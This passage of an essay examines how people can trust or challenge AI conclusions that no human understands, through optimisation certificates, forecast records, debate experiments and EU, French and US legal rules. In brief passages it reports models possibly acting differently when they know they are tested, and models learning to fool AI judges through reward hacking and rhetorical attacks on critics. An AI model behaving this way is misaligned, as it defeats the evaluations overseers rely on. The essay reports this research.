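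An inspector can also use the multipliers to answer some new questions. With a fifth team, the ceiling would be 2 × 5 + 3 = 13, and the ministry could reach it by sending the extra team to the second hospital. The inspector can also see that the certificate would stop being useful if the first hospital made room for five teams. The ceiling would then be 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, but the ministry's four teams could treat at most 12,000 patients. The ceiling would still be correct, but it would no longer show which plan was best.

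A doctor at the second hospital can also use the certificate to see that the plan depends on the figure of 2,000 patients per team. If she shows that the right figure is 4,000, the best plan is to send all four teams to her hospital, where they would treat 16,000 patients.

In this small example the inspector has become an expert. Anyone who follows the three lines of arithmetic understands why no plan does better, so it is no longer true that nobody understands the grounds for the conclusion. A plan for a whole country might have 100,000 limits, and a program would have to do the adding. People would understand the kind of argument, but probably could not explain in a few sentences why a particular ward had to close.

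Another difficulty is that a real ward is either open or closed. With all-or-nothing choices, adding up the limits may give a ceiling higher than any actual plan can reach. Proving that a plan is the best one may then require a far longer argument.

### Three hundred correct forecasts

Now suppose that an AI system predicts every evening whether a river will flood a town the next day. Nobody can follow its reasoning, but officials have checked 300 of its forecasts and all were right. If the system had a 1% chance of being wrong each time, the probability of such a run would be

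0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or slightly less than one in twenty. So the officials can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n correct forecasts without a mistake put the error rate below about 3/n. To get it below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 correct forecasts in a row, which would take 82 years at one a day.

The calculation assumes that new days resemble the old ones and that a mistake on one day does not make a mistake on another more likely. Suppose the river flooded on only two of the 300 days. A program that always predicted "no flood" would have been right 298 times. The system did better, but only two of the days tested whether it can predict a flood. The same calculation for two correct answers shows only that it misses fewer than about 78% of floods. And if somebody builds a dam upstream, even the record on dry days may no longer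 show how accurate the system will be.

AI companies face this problem when they test their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to consider that models may be aware they are being tested. An AI system might behave differently because of the test, a difficulty officials don't face when they check forecasts about a river.

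An inspector who knows only the system's record can tell a resident how often it has been right, but not why it predicts a flood tonight. That may be acceptable for an evacuation, because the resident can go home the next day, everyone will see whether the river rose, and a false alarm will be added to the record. Alex London takes a similar position on medical AI, valuing careful tests on the specific task more than explanations. Closing a ward is harder to reverse than an evacuation and harder to judge by its results.

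### A decision that happens only once

Finally, suppose an AI system advises a government to give up a disputed port in return for a peace treaty. Nobody can write down a formula for how good a peace is, or list the limits on what the other country might do, so there is no certificate. There is no useful track record either, because the government will sign this treaty only once and will never find out what would have happened if it had refused. Even if the system had correctly predicted 300 elections and harvests, it would be hard to say how much that should count here.

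The table shows what an inspector could do in each of the three cases.

| Task | Emergency teams | Flood forecasts | Peace treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors | Yes, in the arithmetic | Only after a forecast fails | Only in facts that people can look up |
| Answer new questions | Some, such as what a fifth team would add | Only about how often the system is right | No |
| Say where the result stops applying | Yes, by redoing the sum when a limit changes | Only by judging which days resemble the old ones | No |
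| Disagree openly | About the figures and the goal | About whether the record is relevant | About the treaty, but not about the system's reasons |
| Bear blame | For the figures and the goal | For relying on the record | For trusting the system at all |

Ministers could still ask the system for its arguments and judge those for themselves. If they found the arguments convincing, they would be acting on grounds people understood, and the treaty would be an ordinary political decision. The decision is harder when the arguments they can follow do not settle the matter, and the system reports high confidence based on many other considerations.

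### AI systems as judges

The ministers might ask another AI system to judge the advice. Research proposals are a good test of this because nobody can prove in advance that a project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score model-written proposals alone, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

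Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 of the 92 pairs, compared with an average of 46 for random guessing. Nearly all the models scored so close to chance that luck could explain their results. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

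The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors acknowledged that the researchers who outperformed the models were pairs who had talked to each other. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points.

More fundamentally, the test measures agreement with experts, so a model that judged research better than any human would lose points whenever it was right and the researchers were wrong. The low scores are a reason not to trust these models as judges, but a high score would not show that a model could be trusted on questions experts cannot answer.

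*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. It reports that current models have a persistent bias towards optimism, which would be a problem if they were used to judge peace treaties.

People may do better if AI systems argue and a human decides. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers before a weaker judge. They hoped refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Špecián similarly proposes that parliaments use AI advisers that debate each other and offer dissenting opinions. This could restore some of the open disagreement the public loses when no human expert understands an AI's conclusion.

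Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on questions about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, which might be false, the share went from 51% to 49%.

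Debate helped, but people who read a debate still answered wrongly about two times in five. Combining group members' votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. In panels of copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer tended to give it up more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, lone judges tended to correct wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

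*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. The critic helped in three of the five model combinations tested, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge took the critic's opinion as testimony, so it checked less than it did without a critic. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

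Extra rounds may matter more during training, when a model learns from an AI judge's scores and may learn to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately weakened judge, which the critic easily swayed when the first debater could not reply. Letting the first debater reply raised accuracy almost to the level that a normal judge reached without the reply. The weakened judge then seemed to concentrate on the mathematical details, even though the debater also used its reply to attack the critic in bold type and capital letters.

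All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. Nobody could do this for the treaty, but a debate about it might still bring out facts that people can check. For example, an official can look up one system's claim that the other country broke its last two treaties, and the ministers will then understand a little more of the case for or against signing. If they accept the claim without checking it, they are in the same position as Goldman's novice, who has heard two experts contradict each other and cannot tell which is right.

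## Rules that require officials or authors to understand

Legislators, judges and professional bodies have already made rules about what people may do with AI conclusions they cannot explain. These rules differ on who must understand what. Few would help the doctor whose ward is closing, because most protect people from decisions about them as individuals, such as a refused loan.

### The French ruling on self-revising algorithms

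In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let the administration base some decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm. Opponents challenged it in the constitutional court, arguing that some algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so officials would not know which rules had led to a decision.

The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC, but set strict conditions. Whoever is responsible for the algorithm must have enough command of it, and of how it changes, to explain to the person affected "en détail et sous une forme intelligible" (in detail and in an intelligible form) how it handled her case. The court also concluded that officials may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules "sans le contrôle et la validation" (without the control and validation) of the person responsible.

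An official has to understand the algorithm before he can give the person affected an explanation. This comes close to the view that a binding decision needs an expert who understands its grounds.

The ban on self-revising algorithms is narrower than the duty to explain. Suppose engineers train a neural network to assess grant applications and then stop its learning, so that it no longer revises its rules. Officials can validate it by testing it on old cases, but they may still be unable to tell a rejected applicant in any detail how it assessed her. If French courts take the duty to explain literally, many opaque systems would fail to meet it even though they never change.

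The Conseil constitutionnel also relied on other safeguards in the law. Officials must disclose that an algorithm made the decision and, if asked, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. They may not rely on the algorithm alone if describing those characteristics would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm processes sensitive data, such as health data. When someone appeals to the administration, the officials who reconsider the case may not rely on the algorithm alone either, so they need at least some grounds of their own.

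These protections apply only to individual decisions that rest entirely on an algorithm. The hospital plan would probably fall outside the ruling because it affects a whole town and a minister would sign it, even if the minister understood only its goal.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

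A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what CK needed to know. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required. In February 2025 the judges ruled in case C-203/22 that people subject to automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation". The firm had to explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, however complex the calculation was. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment*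 (2025), the purpose is to let the person "understand and challenge the automated decision".

The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Claus Beisbart similarly points out that someone can know every step of a calculation without understanding the result. Under the ruling, the firm also has to describe the principles it actually applied, so a plausible story is not enough either.

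But a company might be able to comply without anyone understanding much. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a program rejects an applicant who earns €1,500 a month. An employee could run it again with higher incomes until it accepted her at €1,800, then tell her that figure. This would be true and useful information, but neither she nor the employee would know why €1,800 was enough.

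Pamuk objects that the recipient of such an explanation can decide whether to act on it but cannot examine it. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to get their child back. If it told them to move house or have psychiatric treatment, they would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The explanation would help them get what they wanted while giving the state more power over their lives. Usually, many different changes would have reversed a decision, so whoever chooses which ones to mention also has power over the parents.

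Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards the public has chosen politically. This seems better suited to the hospital plan. The doctor does not want to know what she could change about herself, and learning that her ward would have stayed open with 4,000 more residents in the town would be little comfort.

The European ruling also requires companies that say an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling barred Austria from keeping a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

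This is a good remedy for secrecy. A judge can read a formula that CK isn't allowed to see, with an expert's help if necessary. It helps much less when the company doesn't understand its own system, because the judge would receive a file that nobody could explain to her.

The right to an explanation could still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR.

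### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design systems the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and "correctly interpret" its output. They must also be able to override or stop the system, and they should know that people tend to rely too much on machines.

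The original proposal would have required more. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes a draft under which overseers would have to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Even that wording did not cover the reasons for a particular output.

An overseer can therefore satisfy this part of Article 14 without understanding the reasons for any result. She is like the inspector who knows what a check tests but not why a conclusion is true. Such knowledge is still valuable because it could have kept an overseer of the pneumonia network from sending home patients with asthma.

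The power to override a system is less useful if the overseer can't tell when it is wrong. Overseers can tell in some uses, such as remote biometric identification. Before anyone acts on a match from a street camera, for example, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to verify it separately, and they can compare the faces themselves. Two officials asked to verify the hospital plan would have no similar evidence to check.

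*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement. It also raises the problem of defining clear standards for effective oversight. A regulator can easily check that a ministry has appointed and trained an overseer, but it is harder to check that she would notice a bad plan.

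Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* specifies that the explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

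How much this requires depends on what counts as a main element. A ministry could truthfully say that the system recommended the closure, that an official approved it, and that patient numbers and travel times were the main factors, without explaining why one ward closed and a similar one stayed open. The European consumer organisation BEUC proposes a stricter reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), under which explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The ministry would then have to say more. However, the doctor may not be able to use Article 86 at all, because it covers only certain listed uses of AI, which may not include planning hospital wards.

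Most of these protections are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several parts of the Act:

| Provision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 14, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk requirements, for older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
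| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but with unclear effect before December 2027 |

Article 86 seems to apply already. Its application date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates the amendments, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the amendments change only the dates they specifically address. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

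### Giving reasons in American law

American law has no single rule like these. Federal agencies generally have to give reasons for their decisions, and courts can strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious". The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that agencies can meet this duty even if they use machine learning that nobody can fully interpret.

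Coglianese and Lehr distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires the government to say why. They argue that the law does not demand total transparency of either kind. An agency can give adequate reasons by explaining what an algorithm is for, how it works in general and how the agency designed and validated it.

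Under this approach, an official has to understand the system, but no one has to understand why it reached a given result. The ministry could comply by describing the goal it set, the hospital records it used and the tests it ran, without knowing why the doctor's ward scored badly.

The argument plausibly describes what courts would accept, because American judges usually defer to agencies on technical matters. But Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees a conflict with the principles behind administrative law, one of which is that officials should judge people individually by criteria they have announced. A programmer may be able to show that people with a certain combination of traits generally warrant some treatment, but cannot claim the algorithm has established that a particular person deserves it.

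Bell also argues that a regulation needs an intelligible connection between its means and its end. In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule was crude, since many older pilots were healthier than younger ones, but anyone could see its point. An algorithm might ground fewer healthy pilots by using correlations that nobody can make sense of, much as a shop might predict a customer's taste in shoes from the fruit she buys for breakfast. Bell thinks people would probably not accept a law based on such a correlation, even if it predicted well.

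He adds that agencies themselves need explanations, because officials who don't know how much weight an algorithm gave to each factor will find it hard to tell when to overrule it. Bell also reports evidence that letting officials overrule an algorithm may not improve the results, which weakens this objection.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strongest for predictions about individuals, such as who is likely to have broken a rule. Bell reports that they accept that machine learning has limited use in writing regulations, which requires value judgments and claims about what a new rule would cause. The hospital plan requires both too, because the ministry has to decide how much a longer ambulance journey matters and predict what will happen once the ward is gone. So someone could accept their argument about individual predictions and still doubt that it covers the doctor's ward.

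American agencies have often left the final decision to a person. The Social Security Administration, for example, has used machine learning to find disability claims that are likely to succeed and move them up the queue, but a judge still decides each claim. If the judge understands why the claimant qualifies, the opaque prediction affects only how long people wait.

Other uses fall short of even the modest standard that Coglianese and Lehr defend. Pamuk describes a policy called "Catch and Revoke", which the State Department announced in March 2025. Officials used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, officials reportedly revoked 1,400 visas. The government did not show the students any evidence or explain how it was using the tool. Some officials may have understood the reasons, but the students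 had no way to learn them.

### Authors who have to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, provided one of them can explain the result.

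Levent Alpöge would have struggled to make such a video on the day he released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Under a rule like STOC's, he might have had to wait for Michael Rubinstein's guide or write one himself, even though the theorem was already certain.

A video is weak evidence of understanding, because an author can memorise an explanation an AI system wrote for her. Asking her to predict the result in a new case or find a planted error would be a better test. But STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, and interviewing authors about that many papers would take reviewers a long time.

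The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, also affirms the value of understanding, but it cannot stop anyone from releasing a proof that nobody understands. The Lean and Mathlib communities were right not to wait for an explanation of Alpöge's proof, because they were vouching only for its correctness. A conference that also wants its members to learn from a paper has good reason to ask for an explanation.

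The laws and professional rules can be compared by whether people could comply with them if no human understood the grounds for a result.

| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Possible if nobody understands the grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ruling | The official responsible, then the person affected | How the algorithm handled her case | No, if courts take "in detail" literally |
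| Dun & Bradstreet ruling | The person affected | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Perhaps, by showing how other data would change the result |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | What the system can and cannot do, and what its output means | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Probably, unless courts adopt BEUC's reading |
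| American law, according to Coglianese and Lehr | An official | The system's purpose, design and validation | Yes |
| STOC 2027 | At least one author | The work itself | No, if the video is a genuine explanation |

The French ruling and the STOC rule come closest to requiring expert understanding, but both are less restrictive than a general ban would be. French officials can still use an opaque system as long as they do not rely on it alone, and authors can publish a result elsewhere until they understand it.

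### What members of the public prefer

Surveys and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy. The best-known evidence on how people weigh interpretability against accuracy comes from *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues. They ran seven studies asking 2,475 people who were not AI experts about various real uses of AI. Participants valued interpretability whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person, and regardless of how accurate it was. Interpretability mattered more to them when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce.

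Nussberger and colleagues then made people choose between interpretability and accuracy. Participants tended to prioritize accuracy under the same conditions that had made them value interpretability most. This suggests that many people would want an explanation of the hospital plan, which involves high stakes and scarce beds, but would give it up for a plan that saved more lives. They might not accept the ministry's claim that the plan saved more lives, however, since participants in such studies usually learn a system's accuracy from the researchers.

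A later study by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), compared two kinds of transparency, making an algorithm accessible to outsiders and explaining its decision. Participants read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to the official who made the decision. The results differed between the two scenarios, so they only weakly support any general rule.

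None of these experiments distinguishes AI systems that laypeople cannot understand from systems that no expert can understand. Nussberger and colleagues varied how interpretable a system was, but not who could interpret it. A participant who read that a system was hard to interpret might have assumed that its engineers understood it, and accepted it on that basis. Another might have wanted interpretability only so that an independent expert could check the decision. So neither the preference for accuracy nor the preference for interpretability shows whether the public would accept decisions that nobody understands.

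People may also want a procedure for reasons other than the apparent ones. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to one or more of ten organisations. A random draw made the choice by default, but participants could pay a small amount for some influence over it. The more influence they could get, the more they were willing to pay for it, and the more honestly they paid the tax.

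Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted a say mainly so that the money would go where they wanted, rather than for its own sake. Most participants believed, correctly, that other people would also choose organisations they found acceptable. People might value an expert's understanding for a similar reason, as a way of getting better decisions, but the experiment did not involve AI or explanations.

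A new experiment could test this by telling three groups about the same ward closure and showing them the same convincing evidence that the plan reduced deaths. The first group would receive an explanation they could follow. The second would be told that independent experts understood the reasons, which were too technical to explain briefly. The third would be told that no human understood them. If people cared about experts' understanding only as a sign that the plan worked, the second and third groups should find the closure about equally legitimate. If the third group found it less legitimate, people would seem to want something else from experts, perhaps someone to answer objections. The researchers could test that possibility by adding an appeal to an official with the power to reopen the ward.
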